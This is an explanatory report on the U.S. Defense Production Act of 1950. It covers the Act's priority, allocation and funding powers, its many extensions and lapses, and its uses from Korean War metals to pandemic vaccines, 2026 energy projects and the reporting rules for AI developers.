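# The Defense Production Act: a Korean War Emergency Law and Its Use on Artificial Intelligence

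## What powers does the Defense Production Act give the president?

The Defense Production Act of 1950 is a U.S. federal law that lets the president direct private industry, and help pay for its expansion, for national defense. Under the Act, the government can require companies to fill its orders first, decide who gets scarce materials, lend to manufacturers or buy from them, and make companies answer questions about their business. Recent presidents have used it for vaccines, infant formula, munitions and natural gas. In 2023, the Biden administration used it to require developers of the largest AI models to report to the government. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use it to make the AI company Anthropic lift its limits on military use of its model.

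Congress passed the Act on September 8, 1950, less than three months into the Korean War, when the Truman administration needed weapons from an economy that had returned to civilian production. It modeled the Act on the controls of the Second World War, most of which had lapsed. The First and Second War Powers Acts, of December 1941 and March 1942, had let Franklin Roosevelt's officials put military contracts ahead of civilian ones, divide scarce metals among factories and requisition property. The 1950 law included all of these powers, sometimes in nearly the same words. It says the president may allocate materials "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary, wording that Congress had already used in 1942.

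The original Act had seven titles, of which only Titles I, III and VII remain. After the war, Congress let lapse the powers to requisition property, cap wages and prices, settle labor disputes and control credit, according to *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* (Levin, 2025), testimony by an analyst at Congress's nonpartisan research service. Most of the remaining provisions will also lapse on December 11, 2026 unless Congress renews them. That date comes from an extension that became law in September (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026).

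### Title I: following a rated order

Title I is the coercive part of the Act. Section 101(a) lets the president require a company to accept a contract and perform it ahead of any other work if he considers the contract "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". It also lets him allocate materials, services and facilities on the same condition.

Neither power depends on a declared emergency. Under section 101(a), the president needs only a judgment about national defense, which the Act defines broadly enough to include energy, disaster preparedness and critical infrastructure. In section 101(d), Congress told agencies to write rules for using Title I "under both emergency and nonemergency conditions". By contrast, the president must declare a national emergency before imposing sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. A bill now before the House would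 confine the priority power to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

If the Air Force wants a radar set, for example, its contracting officer can use the priority power to make the contract a rated order, which the supplier must accept and fill ahead of its other work. The Commerce Department's regulation, which CustomsMobile (2025) reproduces, requires the order to include a priority rating, a specific delivery date ("as soon as possible" does not count), a signature, and a statement that certifies the order for national defense use.

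An order for a radar set is rated DO-A7 or DX-A7. The DO or DX indicates the order's priority, and A7 identifies the program, which is defense electronics and communications equipment. Under Subpart 11.6 of the federal purchasing rules, all DX orders take priority over all DO orders, which take priority over unrated orders. All DO orders have equal priority, regardless of program. The Commerce Department can also issue a directive that overrides any rating.

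The radar maker has fifteen working days to accept or reject a DO order in writing, and ten for a DX order. For disaster orders, the government can demand an answer within six hours if the hazard has already struck, or within twelve if it is imminent. After the hurricanes of 2017, the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Title I to issue 515 rated orders and contracts in a little over three months, by Levin's count, for work such as building housing and repairing electrical systems.

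The default answer is yes. The regulation in CustomsMobile's copy allows a supplier to refuse on five grounds:

- The customer will not or cannot meet the supplier's regular terms of sale or payment.
- The supplier does not sell the item or perform the service.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in two years.
- The customer, if it is anyone other than the US government, makes the item itself.
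- Filling the order would break another Commerce order under the Act or related statutes.

A supplier that cannot meet the delivery date must reject it and offer the earliest date it can meet. It may not reject a date because it is busy with ordinary customers.

The regulation that sets out these grounds applies them "unless otherwise directed by Commerce". Under them, a rated order seems fairly modest, since it moves the government ahead of other customers for something already on sale. The statute is broader and covers any person whom the president finds "capable" of performing the contract. It is unclear how much the two standards differ. In April 2020 the Department of Health and Human Services used Title I for a $489.4 million contract under which the carmaker General Motors was to produce 30,000 ventilators. General Motors accepted the contract, so the case did not settle whether a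 company can refuse to make a product outside its normal line.

Once the radar maker accepts the rated order, it must delay unrated orders only if it cannot meet every deadline, but it must then do so even if that means diverting goods that are half-built or ready to ship. DX orders take priority over DO orders in the same way. If two orders have equal rank, the supplier first fills the one with the earlier delivery date, or the one it received first if both are due on the same day. The Act forbids the supplier from charging higher prices or setting different terms for rated work than for comparable unrated work.

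The rating also applies down the supply chain. If the radar maker needs semiconductors, it must order them under the same DO-A7 rating, and the chip supplier must do the same with its own suppliers. An Air Force contract can therefore change which orders a company fills first, even if that company has never dealt with the Air Force. Purchases below a threshold of at least $125,000 can go without a rating if the goods will arrive in time without one.

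A company that willfully disobeys commits a crime, punishable under section 103 by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a large corporation, so section 706 is probably more useful. It lets the president ask a federal court to order compliance, and a company that disobeyed the court would be in contempt.

Congress limited these powers. Title I does not cover contracts of employment, so the government cannot use a rated order to force an engineer to work. The president cannot impose wage or price controls under the Act without a joint resolution of Congress, or ration gasoline among classes of consumers without congressional approval. The government cannot use Title I to make a private person help produce chemical or biological weapons unless the president or a cabinet-level designee authorizes it.

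### Allocation and the civilian market

A rated order concerns one contract. An allocation controls how materials, services or facilities are distributed or used more generally. The government might tell a producer to hold back part of its output for defense buyers, for example, or limit how much of a metal each manufacturer may use. This is much closer to running a sector of the economy, and section 101(b) puts a brake on it. The president may not control "the general distribution of any material in the civilian market" without making two findings:

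1. The material is scarce, critical and essential to the national defense.
2. The government cannot otherwise meet defense needs for it without dislocating normal civilian distribution so badly as to create "appreciable hardship".

The second finding requires the president to conclude that defense buying, left to the ordinary market, would disrupt civilian supply so much that managed distribution would be better. A shortage alone does not satisfy this requirement.

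The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as a condition on all of Title I, but the wording of section 101(b) supports a narrower reading. It ties the findings to control of the general civilian market, and an order that moves one radar set ahead in a factory's schedule does not control a market. Section 101(b) also mentions only materials, while the allocation power covers services and facilities too. The Act's definition of "materials" partly closes this gap, because it includes technical information and services ancillary to the materials' use.

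In February 2026, for example, President Trump made the findings for elemental phosphorus and for herbicides based on the common weedkiller glyphosate. His order, *Promoting the National Defense by Ensuring an Adequate Supply of Elemental Phosphorus* (White House, 2026), also gave the Title I powers over both products to the Secretary of Agriculture.

A separate provision for energy, Section 101(c), which Congress added in 1975, lets the president use priorities and allocations to maximize domestic energy supplies. He must first find that the materials or services are scarce, critical and essential for purposes such as producing or conserving energy, and that the work cannot reasonably go ahead without the order.

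### Title III: loans, purchases and the fund

Title III lets the government spend money to create new production capacity, whereas a rated order uses capacity that already exists. The government can guarantee a private bank's loan to a manufacturer (section 301) or lend directly (section 302). Under section 303, it can buy goods, subsidize domestic materials, or install its own equipment in private factories. It can also make a purchase commitment, which is a promise to buy output that a company has yet to produce, for up to ten years. A firm with no certain customers may struggle to finance a new plant, and this commitment can help it get a loan.

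Congress put more conditions on these powers than on those in Title I. A direct loan is available only when the borrower cannot get private credit on reasonable terms, and Congress must appropriate money in advance for both loans and guarantees. Before a section 303 purchase, the president must determine in writing that the product is essential to national defense, that American industry cannot reasonably be expected to supply it in time without help, and that the purchase is the most cost-effective, expedient and practical way to meet the need. He cannot delegate that determination, and he must also notify the House and Senate banking committees. Section 303 requires an act of Congress if total spending on a single shortfall would exceed $50 million.

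During any declared national emergency, the president can waive the section 303 requirements, and the text does not require the emergency to concern the product he wants to buy. Without an emergency, he can still waive them by finding that a shortfall would severely impair national defense capability. Section 301 also drops its required determinations for loan guarantees during an emergency. Section 302, on direct loans, reverses this rule and requires the determinations during an emergency, which is hard to explain as deliberate policy.

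The Defense Production Act Fund, a Treasury account managed by the Secretary of Defense, holds most of the money for Title III. If the balance exceeds $750 million at the end of a fiscal year, the excess goes back to the general Treasury. The cap excludes money the government has already committed and money Congress appropriated that year, so it limits how much the Fund can save up but not how much it can spend.

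Title III went almost unused between the late 1960s and the mid-1980s, but spending has grown quickly in recent years. By Levin's figures, Congress gave the Fund about $952 million from fiscal 2010 through 2019 and at least $4.4 billion over the next six years. The Congressional Research Service puts appropriations for all the Act's activities since fiscal 2020 at $13.1 billion or more, although $10 billion of that came from the pandemic relief law of 2021 and may never have passed through the Fund. For fiscal 2027, the Defense Department asked for about $30.4 billion, including $6.8 billion for critical chemicals and $5.6 billion for missiles and munitions.

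### Title VII: the general provisions

Title VII contains definitions, procedures and several largely unrelated powers. Section 705 lets the government demand information from companies, including through mandatory questionnaires called industrial base surveys. Section 707, the liability shield, protects a company from damages and penalties for acts resulting from complying with an order under the Act, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Section 708 lets companies cooperate under government-sponsored voluntary agreements, which give them a defense against antitrust claims. Under Section 721, the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, an interagency body that operates separately from the rest of the Act, reviews foreign investment.

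### Who uses the powers

Congress gave nearly all of these powers to "the President", but presidents have delegated most of them, mainly through Executive Order 13603, which Barack Obama signed in March 2012. *Adjusting Certain Delegations* (2026), by the law firm Covington, calls the order the government's operating manual for the Act and stresses that it is a standing delegation. It stays in force between crises, so a cabinet secretary can use Title I without a new order from the president.

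For Title I, the order first requires a written determination that a program promotes the national defense. The Secretary of Defense makes this determination for military programs, the Secretary of Energy for energy programs, and the Secretary of Homeland Security for most others. The order then divides control over goods among departments by type. The Department of Agriculture controls food, Energy controls energy, Health and Human Services controls health resources, Transportation controls civil transport, Defense controls water, and Commerce controls everything else.

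The Defense Department is the heaviest user of the Act, although its own share of the authority covers water. Commerce authorizes other agencies to place rated orders under its regulation, so an Air Force officer buying a radar set uses Commerce's authority. Computer chips and most computing services would also fall into Commerce's share, since they are not assigned to any other department.

The head of any agency that buys for national defense can use Title III powers, except for the determinations that the president must make himself. In March 2025 President Trump also gave these powers to the US International Development Finance Corporation, a government lender, to help finance domestic mineral production.

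The delegations changed twice more in 2026, both times over energy. Under the 2012 order, Commerce held most of the section 101(c) power, and Energy only determined whether the materials, services or facilities in question were critical and essential. An order of March 13 let the Secretary of Energy use the power directly as well. According to Covington, it also clarified that an agency head who already holds a delegated power can use it without first sending the president a recommendation. On September 8, the White House's *Adjusting Certain Delegations Under the Defense Production Act* (2026) gave the Secretary of the Interior some of the energy powers, including section 101(c), and allowed each secretary to act independently of the others. If Interior and Energy disagree about a form of energy, the dispute goes first to the National Energy Dominance Council, a White House body, and also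 to the National Security Council if it involves defense infrastructure or military operations.

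## How has a 1950 war measure stayed in force?

The Act was first set to expire on June 30, 1951, less than ten months after Truman signed it. Congress has moved the date 55 times, most recently to December 11, 2026. It has dropped four of the seven original titles and let the rest lapse at least twice, including once during a war.

### The four titles that expired in 1953

The four titles that Congress dropped affected daily life much more than the three that remain. They let the government requisition property (Title II), control wages and prices (Title IV), settle labor disputes (Title V) and, through the Federal Reserve, regulate consumer and real estate loans (Title VI).

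Truman was slow to use these powers. Bell's *A Little-known Bill of Great National Significance*, an Army War College history, says that his limited use of them in the autumn of 1950 failed to speed up military production or calm the public. Shoppers panicked and hoarded food. When China entered the war in late November, Truman set up an Office of Defense Mobilization under Charles E. Wilson, the president of General Electric. Wilson directed nineteen agencies, which together controlled almost every part of the economy.

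These controls did not last long. Titles IV and V ended on April 30, 1953, and Titles II and VI on June 30, according to *Termination of chapter*, the U.S. Code's sunset clause and its amendment history. Congress extended the other three titles for two years. It had already extended the Act three times, though Taxpayers for Common Sense, a budget watchdog group, calls this extension the first reauthorization.

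Wage and price controls ended because the new president, Dwight Eisenhower, did not want them. He told Congress in his State of the Union address of February 1953 that he would not ask to renew them, and he began lifting them within days. The Federal Reserve had already suspended its credit rules in 1952. Title V had less purpose once the government stopped deciding which raises to allow. It is less clear why the requisition power ended, but officials probably had little use for it, since a rated order usually gets the goods without a seizure. The Selective Service Act of 1948 also still let the president take over a plant that refused a military order.

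The remaining titles supported a military buildup that continued after the armistice of July 1953. According to Bell, Eisenhower used the Act to enlarge the national stockpile, pay for mineral exploration and spread factories around the country. These powers mainly affected defense suppliers, so fewer people had a reason to object to them than to price controls, which affected every shop.

Congress can revive an expired power, though. In August 1970 it extended the Act to 1972 in a law that also contained a new statute on wages and prices, the Economic Stabilization Act. Richard Nixon used the new statute to freeze wages and prices a year later, and Congress let it expire in 1974.

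### The steel seizure of 1952

In the spring of 1952, Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without using Title II, which was still law. The steelworkers' union had called a strike for April 9. The government's Wage Stabilization Board had recommended a raise, and the companies would not pay it unless they could increase prices by more than officials would allow. On April 8 Truman ordered his Secretary of Commerce, Charles Sawyer, to take over the mills and keep them running for the war. The companies sued, and on June 2 the Supreme Court ruled for them, 6–3, in Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer.

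Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that the president's authority for such an order had to come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution, and he found it in neither. Both the Defense Production Act and the Selective Service Act let the government take property, but the government admitted that it had not met the conditions of either. Taking real property under the Defense Production Act could require a condemnation suit, and the government's lawyers called the act's procedure "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". After the ruling, the steelworkers went on strike for more than seven weeks.

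Courts now rely mostly on a concurring opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, which sorts presidential actions by their relation to Congress. A president has the most power when he acts with Congress's authorization. His power is uncertain when Congress has been silent, and at its "lowest ebb" when he acts against Congress's expressed or implied will. Jackson put the steel seizure in the last group because Congress had passed laws on when the government could seize property, and Truman had bypassed them.

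So even during a war, the president could not bypass a statute's conditions by citing the emergency. The ruling also made the Act more valuable to later presidents. An order that follows the Act falls into Jackson's strongest category of presidential power, and without the Act the same order might fall into the weakest. Any administration therefore has a reason to want the Act renewed, even if it has no immediate plans to use it.

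The Court struck down Truman's order. Title II of the Act, which covered property seizure, stayed on the books for another year. Some accounts misstate the ruling, including *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act in the Era of Defense Mobilization* (Cecire, 2025), which says the Court struck down the Act's early provisions on property seizure.

### Fifty-five extensions

The Code's amendment history contains 52 dated extensions from 1951 through 2018, and Congress has passed three more since. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) gives a more cautious "at least 53". The median extension moved the date by one year, but there is a lot of variation around it:

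| How far Congress moved the date | Number of extensions |
|---|---|
| Six months or less | 21 |
| More than six months, less than a year | 6 |
| 12 or 13 months | 7 |
| About two years | 13 |
| Two and a half to four years | 4 |
| Five or six years | 4 |

From 1956 to 1968 Congress renewed the Act regularly, passing seven two-year extensions in a row, nearly all of them in June. Renewals then became erratic. Between 1970 and 1992 Congress extended the Act 29 times, including four times in the first half of 1980 and once, in October 1990, for five days. In the late 1990s it extended the Act annually, and from 2003 to 2018 it mostly renewed the Act for five or six years at a time.

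Congress has therefore reconsidered the Act fewer than 55 times, because many of the short extensions only postponed a decision. The Congressional Research Service points out that a short extension gives members more time to debate amendments, which renewal bills often include. The four extensions in 1980, for example, appear to have been part of one long negotiation.

Until 2009, the sunset clause also let the president end the Act early by proclamation, and let Congress do so by concurrent resolution, which does not need the president's signature. Neither ever did, and Congress removed the option when it renewed the Act that year.

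### The sections that never expire

Four sections stay in force whatever happens to the end date:

- Section 104, which contains the limits on wage and price controls and on chemical and biological weapons, has been exempt from the sunset since 2009.
- Section 707, the liability shield, has been exempt since 2003.
- Section 708, on voluntary agreements, has been exempt since 1971.
- Section 721, on foreign investment, has been exempt since 1991.

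Of these, only section 721 lets the government stop companies from doing something they want to do. Section 104 restrains the president, and the other two protect businesses that cooperate with the government. If the Act lapsed, a company would still be protected for orders it had already followed, but officials could not issue new ones under Title I.

The sunset clause also limits the effect of a lapse. Under section 717(c), agencies can keep paying for and carrying out any contract, guarantee or other commitment they made before the end date. A 1952 paragraph about lawsuits over payments to milk cooperatives is also permanent.

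### When Congress missed the deadline

The Congressional Research Service lists "at least two" lapses in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991 and from October to November 2025. The true number is probably higher. Presidents signed 25 of the 55 extensions after the previous end date had passed, according to the dates in the Code and the 2025 law. Many of these gaps lasted only a few days, and temporary laws missing from the Code's list may have covered others. But one gap lasted almost eight months, from March 1 to October 28, 1992.

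Congress backdated the 1992 extension to March 1, which may be why it does not appear on the list. That cannot be the whole explanation, since Congress also backdated the extension that ended the 1990–91 lapse. Congress can retroactively approve what officials did during a gap, but the Constitution forbids retroactive criminal laws, so prosecutors could not charge a company for having refused a rated order during the gap.

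The lapse of 1990–91 covered the whole Gulf War, from the first air strikes in January 1991 to the ceasefire at the end of February. When Iraq invaded Kuwait on August 2, 1990, the Act had eight days left to run. Congress extended it to September 30, then by five days, then by fifteen. It expired on October 20, and Congress did not revive it until August 17, 1991.

The military could still put its orders first. On January 8, 1991, shortly before the air war began, President George H. W. Bush signed Executive Order 12742, which let agencies place priority orders under older laws. One of them, section 18 of the Selective Service Act, requires companies to give priority to orders for articles and materials that Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons program. Another applied in wartime or when war was imminent. These laws were harsher than the Defense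 Production Act in one respect, because a company that refused an order could lose control of its plant.

They were also much narrower. Section 18 covers goods and does not mention services, and it does not help a civilian agency respond to a hurricane or a fuel shortage. These laws also could not replace Title III loans and purchases or the mandatory surveys under section 705. The lapse also suspended the president's power to block foreign takeovers, which Congress had added to the Act in 1988 and had not yet exempted from the sunset. Congress made that power permanent in the same law that revived the Act, presumably because of the lapse.

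The 2025 lapse began when Congress failed to fund the government by September 30 and ended on November 12 with the law that reopened federal agencies. The government lost the same powers as in 1990, except that it could still review takeovers. Section 18 still covered military goods, and existing contracts continued under section 717(c). But agencies could not use the Act for new Title III deals, new surveys or rated orders for civilian purposes.

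It is unclear how much the lapses mattered in practice. The Congressional Research Service does not name any order, loan or survey that failed because of either one. The effect of the 2025 lapse is especially hard to judge because the shutdown sent home many of the officials who might otherwise have started something new.

### Three short extensions since 2025

The November 2025 law extended the Act only until January 30, 2026, as the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains. In December, Congress used the annual defense policy bill to move the date to September 30, 2026. In the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Statement on Bipartisan Reauthorization of Defense Production Act* (2025), Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, welcomed the extension as a bipartisan measure she had introduced with the Republican Tim Scott.

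The third extension is a single sentence in a stopgap funding bill. In the Congressional Record (2026), it appears between a provision on overseas food aid and one on fees for regulating toxic chemicals. The bill began as a measure on duty-free imports from Africa, but the Senate replaced its contents with the funding package. The House took up the Senate's version on September 1, and Trump signed it the next day, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

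That bill set December 11 as the end date for both the Act and federal funding. As of November 30, Congress had not passed another stopgap (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). Mike Rounds, a Republican senator on the Appropriations Committee, expected one lasting until February or March, and the administration had reportedly suggested March 31. The next stopgap would be an obvious place to extend the Act again, but Congress had not passed one by early December. According to the Congressional Research Service, a House committee approved a fuller rewrite, the DPA Modernization Act, 41–0 in April. It has not become law.

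### Why Congress keeps renewing it

Congress has most often renewed the Act through standalone bills, according to the Congressional Research Service. A typical one, *Public Law 106-363* (2000), has two short sections that change "2000" to "2001" in the end date and in a related funding provision. Congress did not have to pass it, and Bill Clinton signed it almost four weeks after the Act had expired. Since 2018, every extension has been part of an annual defense bill or a stopgap funding bill. Attachment to bills that Congress has to pass may therefore explain the Act's recent survival, but it does not explain the whole period.

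Attaching renewal to other legislation can also cause the Act to lapse. In 2025 it lapsed for six weeks because its renewal depended on negotiations over an unrelated dispute that had shut down the government. The same could happen at the December 2026 deadline.

Another possible explanation is that the Act's beneficiaries keep it in force. Grabow (2026), in *The Defense Production Act*, an essay for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act has let administrations of both parties subsidize favored industries. Some evidence supports this. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) reported in October that the latest money was for a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York. Members of Congress also seem to argue more about who should get the money than about whether the program should exist. In the last Congress, some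 proposed barring the Act's use for electric vehicles and solar panels. Bills in the current Congress would stop presidents from denying Title III aid to companies because they work in fossil fuels, and would add housing to the definition of national defense.

However, the subsidies cannot explain the earlier renewals. Congress extended the Act 22 times between 1968 and 1984, when the Title III subsidy program was almost idle. Subsidies are a much better explanation for the years since 2020, when the sums became large.

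Low visibility probably helps as well. Bell's title calls the Act a "little-known bill", and few voters would notice one sentence about it between food aid and chemical fees. The Federal Emergency Management Agency is formally the lead agency for the Act, but Cecire describes the agency's role as largely incidental and notes that Congress has questioned its apparent indifference. Because the Act is obscure, few people organize against renewing it, but few push for renewal either, which would fit with how often Congress has been late.

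But the Act has been better known since the pandemic, and it is still in force. In September 2026, seven months after the Pentagon's threat against Anthropic, Congress extended the Act without changing any of its powers. Members who disliked that threat could have asked for a limit on Title I in return for their votes, but the extension was part of a stopgap funding bill, which was a poor place for that argument because the alternative was a government shutdown.

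The remaining explanation, actual need, seems to be the best one over the long run, at least for Title I. The Defense Department reportedly places about 300,000 rated orders a year, by Cecire's figures, as a routine part of its buying. An agency that uses a power this often will ask Congress to keep it. The United States did fight the Gulf War while the Act had lapsed, which is some evidence that the Act is not indispensable. But it relied on laws that cover fewer purchases and under which companies can lose their plants, so they are poorly suited to routine buying in peacetime.

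The military also needed the Act before the recent growth in subsidies. During the Vietnam War, Bell writes, the government used the Act mainly for military supply, and during the oil shocks of the 1970s it made oil companies supply the armed forces before civilian customers. In both periods, the government barely used Title III, and Congress kept renewing the Act, sometimes for only a few weeks at a time.

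## How did "national defense" come to cover energy and pandemics?

Nearly every power in the Act depends on the phrase "national defense". Congress has amended its definition six times, usually in a renewal bill and mostly to expand it. Presidents have also read the phrase broadly, sometimes years before Congress agreed with them.

### Six amendments

The 1950 definition of "national defense" covered "operations and activities of the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission" and any other agency "substantially concerned with the national defense". The definition was circular, but it referred to government bodies that did military work.

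The present definition is a list of programs. It begins with "programs for military and energy production or construction" and includes aid to foreign countries for their armed forces or critical infrastructure. It also covers "homeland security, stockpiling, space, and any directly related activity". A second sentence adds "emergency preparedness activities" under the Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration". The amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* (2023) show when Congress changed the wording:

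| Year | Change to the definition |
|---|---|
| 1953 | New wording, with construction, stockpiling and military aid to any foreign country |
| 1970 | Space |
| 1992 | General rewrite, with energy of all kinds in place of atomic energy |
| 1994 | Emergency preparedness |
| 2003 | Protection and restoration of critical infrastructure |
| 2009 | Homeland security, and aid for foreign critical infrastructure |

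Congress brought energy in general into the definition of "national defense" in 1992, when it rewrote the definition and dropped "atomic" from the phrase "military and atomic energy production or construction". *Rebooting the Defense Production Act*, a 2025 report from the Hudson Institute, a think tank, dates the change to 1980, but the Code lists no amendment to the definition in that year. Congress had already approved civilian energy uses through other sections of the Act. In 1975 it passed section 101(c), on energy priorities. The 1980 law designated energy as a "strategic and critical material", which opened Title III to energy projects, and added energy supplies to the Act's declaration of policy.

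The 1994 amendment included emergency preparedness in "national defense", so the Act could be used for emergencies unrelated to war, such as a hurricane. The Stafford Act defines emergency preparedness as preparing for a hazard to the civilian population, dealing with its immediate effects and making emergency repairs to vital utilities.

"Critical infrastructure" is broader still, covering systems and assets so vital that their loss would have "a debilitating impact on national security". Congress specified that national security here includes "national economic security and national public health or safety". "Homeland security" is narrower than it sounds, because all four efforts the Act lists under it concern terrorism.

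The Act's definition of "national defense" does not mention pandemics. A pandemic fits it fairly easily, as a hazard to civilians and a threat to public health, but the executive branch still has to make that argument. It needs a longer argument to cover infant formula, for which the Biden administration used the Act in 2022.

In 2009 Congress also loosened several supporting definitions. A "critical technology", which Title III can finance, is now "any technology designated by the President to be essential to the national defense". The previous definition covered technologies in certain government plans and emerging ones that the president added. Congress also renamed the "domestic defense industrial base" the "domestic industrial base". "Critical components" had previously been limited to parts of military equipment identified by the Secretary of Defense, but Congress now let the president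 identify equipment of any kind.

The Hudson Institute also credits Obama's 2012 order with expanding the definition, but the passage it quotes repeats the 2009 statute. A president cannot amend a statute by executive order, but can decide that a particular product or project falls within the statute's definition.

### Metals, oil and synthetic fuel

The first large use of Title III was for metals. Under Truman and Eisenhower, the government lent money to mines and smelters and promised to buy their output, partly for the national stockpile. Bell counts more than 1,700 federally backed loans, worth over $4 billion, under a borrowing authority that lasted until the mid-1970s. US aluminum production roughly doubled, from 720,000 tons a year in 1950 to 1.5 million in 1954.

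By 1965, the Act's programs had lost more than $1.3 billion. The U.S. government paid for a nickel plant at Nicaro, Cuba, which Fidel Castro's government then seized. In 1955, spending under the Act covered almost 75 minerals and metals and 16 percent of the nation's aluminum production. Many executives complained that this spending raised prices and left too little for civilian customers, and Eisenhower eventually released some of the metal.

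The legal basis was in little doubt, because aircraft need aluminum and the 1953 definition of "national defense" named stockpiling. In August 1953, Congress also extended the Act's purchase programs for tungsten, manganese and several other ores by two years.

Oil was a harder case. In 1974, after the Arab oil embargo, Richard Nixon used the Act to give the Trans-Alaska Pipeline priority access to materials. Critics said this forced suppliers to sell to the project against their will. Atomic energy was then the only form of energy mentioned in the Act's definition of "national defense," and section 101(c) did not yet exist, so Nixon presumably relied on his own general judgment that oil mattered to defense. That judgment was reasonable, since the armed forces depend on oil, but Congress did not write it into the Act until a year later.

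Jimmy Carter began using the Act in 1979 to fund research into making fuel from coal and natural gas. In 1980 Congress added several sections on synthetic fuel to Title III, and the government set up a Synthetic Fuels Corporation. Ronald Reagan cut off the corporation's funding and sold it. The sections stayed in the law until 2009, when Congress rewrote Title III without them. Congress has rarely taken a civilian program out of the Act.

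### California's gas shortage in 2001

In January 2001, California's largest utility, Pacific Gas and Electric, was close to bankruptcy, and its natural gas suppliers feared that it would not pay them. On his last full day in office, Bill Clinton used Title I to make the suppliers keep selling to the utility. George W. Bush's administration extended the orders into early February and then let them expire. The government spent no money on the gas because the utility still had to pay for it. The orders kept gas flowing for less than three weeks, and the utility filed for bankruptcy in April.

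By then the definition of national defense included energy, and section 101(c) explicitly covered energy supplies. The dispute was over whether a shortage like California's belonged under a defense law. Critics blamed the state's management and policies, and the Hudson Institute agrees. Phil Gramm, the Republican who chaired the Senate Banking Committee, called the Act the "most powerful and potentially dangerous American law" and warned that states might use national security as a pretext for getting help with problems their own policies had caused.

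Military uses continued alongside the civilian ones. In 2007, when roadside bombs were killing American troops in Iraq, the Pentagon gave mine-resistant vehicles a DX rating, which put them first in line for steel. In 2011 the Obama administration used section 705 to question telecommunications companies about their networks, including any foreign-made hardware and software, because it feared Chinese espionage. (The Biden administration would use the same section for AI developers in 2023.)

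Under Obama, the Navy also committed $30 million to help finance biofuels for ships and aircraft. This had a direct military purpose, but Senator John McCain called it an "alarming departure from the traditional use of this authority".

### Ventilators and vaccines

Donald Trump declared a national emergency over COVID-19 on March 13, 2020. Five days later he gave the Department of Health and Human Services the Title I power over health and medical resources. On March 27 he extended Title III powers to that department and to Homeland Security, and waived most of the conditions on section 303 purchases while the emergency lasted.

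Although the Defense Production Act's definition of "national defense" does not name pandemics, Congress clearly accepted the law's use against COVID-19 and funded it. The CARES Act, the relief law that Trump signed on March 27, 2020, provided $1 billion for purchases under the Defense Production Act and suspended for two years the $50 million limit on spending to correct a single shortfall. In 2021 Congress added another $10 billion.

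Agencies used Title I for the pandemic at least 73 times between March 2020 and September 2021, according to a count by federal auditors that the Congressional Research Service cites. General Motors finished delivering its 30,000 ventilators around the start of September 2020. The Federal Emergency Management Agency also used the allocation power to keep scarce protective equipment from leaving the country, apparently the first allocation since the end of the Cold War. Trump's April 2020 order on meatpacking plants raised questions about safety rules and liability.

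For vaccines, the government combined rated orders with purchase commitments. Operation Warp Speed, the federal vaccine program, promised to buy doses before regulators had approved them. Building a factory for a vaccine that might fail was a large risk, and the government took over much of it so that companies could build production lines early. The combination is probably the best example of what the Act can do in a civilian emergency.

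The Hudson Institute finds little evidence that, apart from the vaccines, the spending made medical supply chains safer in the longer term. It notes that auditors still reported the same weaknesses after the pandemic and that Health and Human Services had trouble using its new powers.

Bell writes that the Defense Department also used some of the CARES Act funds to support its own industrial base through the downturn.

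### Clean energy, approved and revoked

In June 2022 Joe Biden signed determinations under section 303 that let the Energy Department support American production of solar panels, transformers and other equipment for clean energy and the power grid. The department argued that this would cut household bills and strengthen national security. Two months later, the Inflation Reduction Act provided $500 million for uses of the Defense Production Act, available until September 2024. The Energy Department's first awards, $169 million in November 2023, went to factories making electric heat pumps.

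The legal basis was stronger than critics tend to admit. The Act's definition of "national defense" included energy production, and since 2009 the Act has also contained a finding by Congress that domestic energy supplies should grow "through reliance on renewable energy sources", including solar and wind power. *Would You Believe that, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* (Farber, 2026) points out this language. The finding is guidance. It does not grant a power or establish that a heat pump is essential to defense, so Biden had to make that determination himself.

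Trump revoked the determinations in March 2025, and the White House called the program an abuse of the Act. Because a determination is a presidential decision, the next president can undo it without Congress. Title III is therefore unreliable for an industry that needs ten years of steady support.

### Munitions, coal and gas in 2026

In June 2026, Trump used the Act to increase weapons production, a return to its original purpose that would have fitted the 1950 definition of "national defense." The war with Iran had strained American stocks of munitions, including interceptor missiles, according to The National's *Trump uses Cold War-era law to boost US weapon supplies* (2026).

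The energy projects of 2026 rely on the later one. Their money comes from the Republicans' budget law of July 2025, which provided $1 billion for purchases under the Act, available until September 30, 2027. The Energy Department describes this as money for "energy-related projects deemed critical to national security", but Roll Call reports that the law does not require it to be spent on such projects. The drafters had fossil fuel projects in mind and left them out of the text to avoid breaking budget rules.

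Trump then supplied the missing detail. After giving the Secretary of Energy more authority in March 2026, he signed a series of determinations. They named natural gas, grid equipment, and oil production and refining, among other things, as essential to national defense. By late October, the department had announced plans for about three-quarters of the money:

| Project | Maximum funding | Announced |
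|---|---|---|
| Upgrades at 13 coal-fired power plants | $425 million | June |
| West Gateway export terminal in Oakland, California | $75 million | June |
| Power lines in Virginia and West Virginia | $50 million | October |
| Constitution Pipeline, from Pennsylvania to New York | $42 million | October |
| Oil refineries, not yet chosen | $150 million | October |

These add up to $742 million, although the final awards could be smaller. Rodas (2026), in *Trump Funds Two New Coal Plants and Extends Another Dozen*, reports about $700 million for the coal awards alone. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Expand Coal Capacity* puts them at up to $500 million. The department announced a separate $350 million coal program the same day, which may explain the difference.

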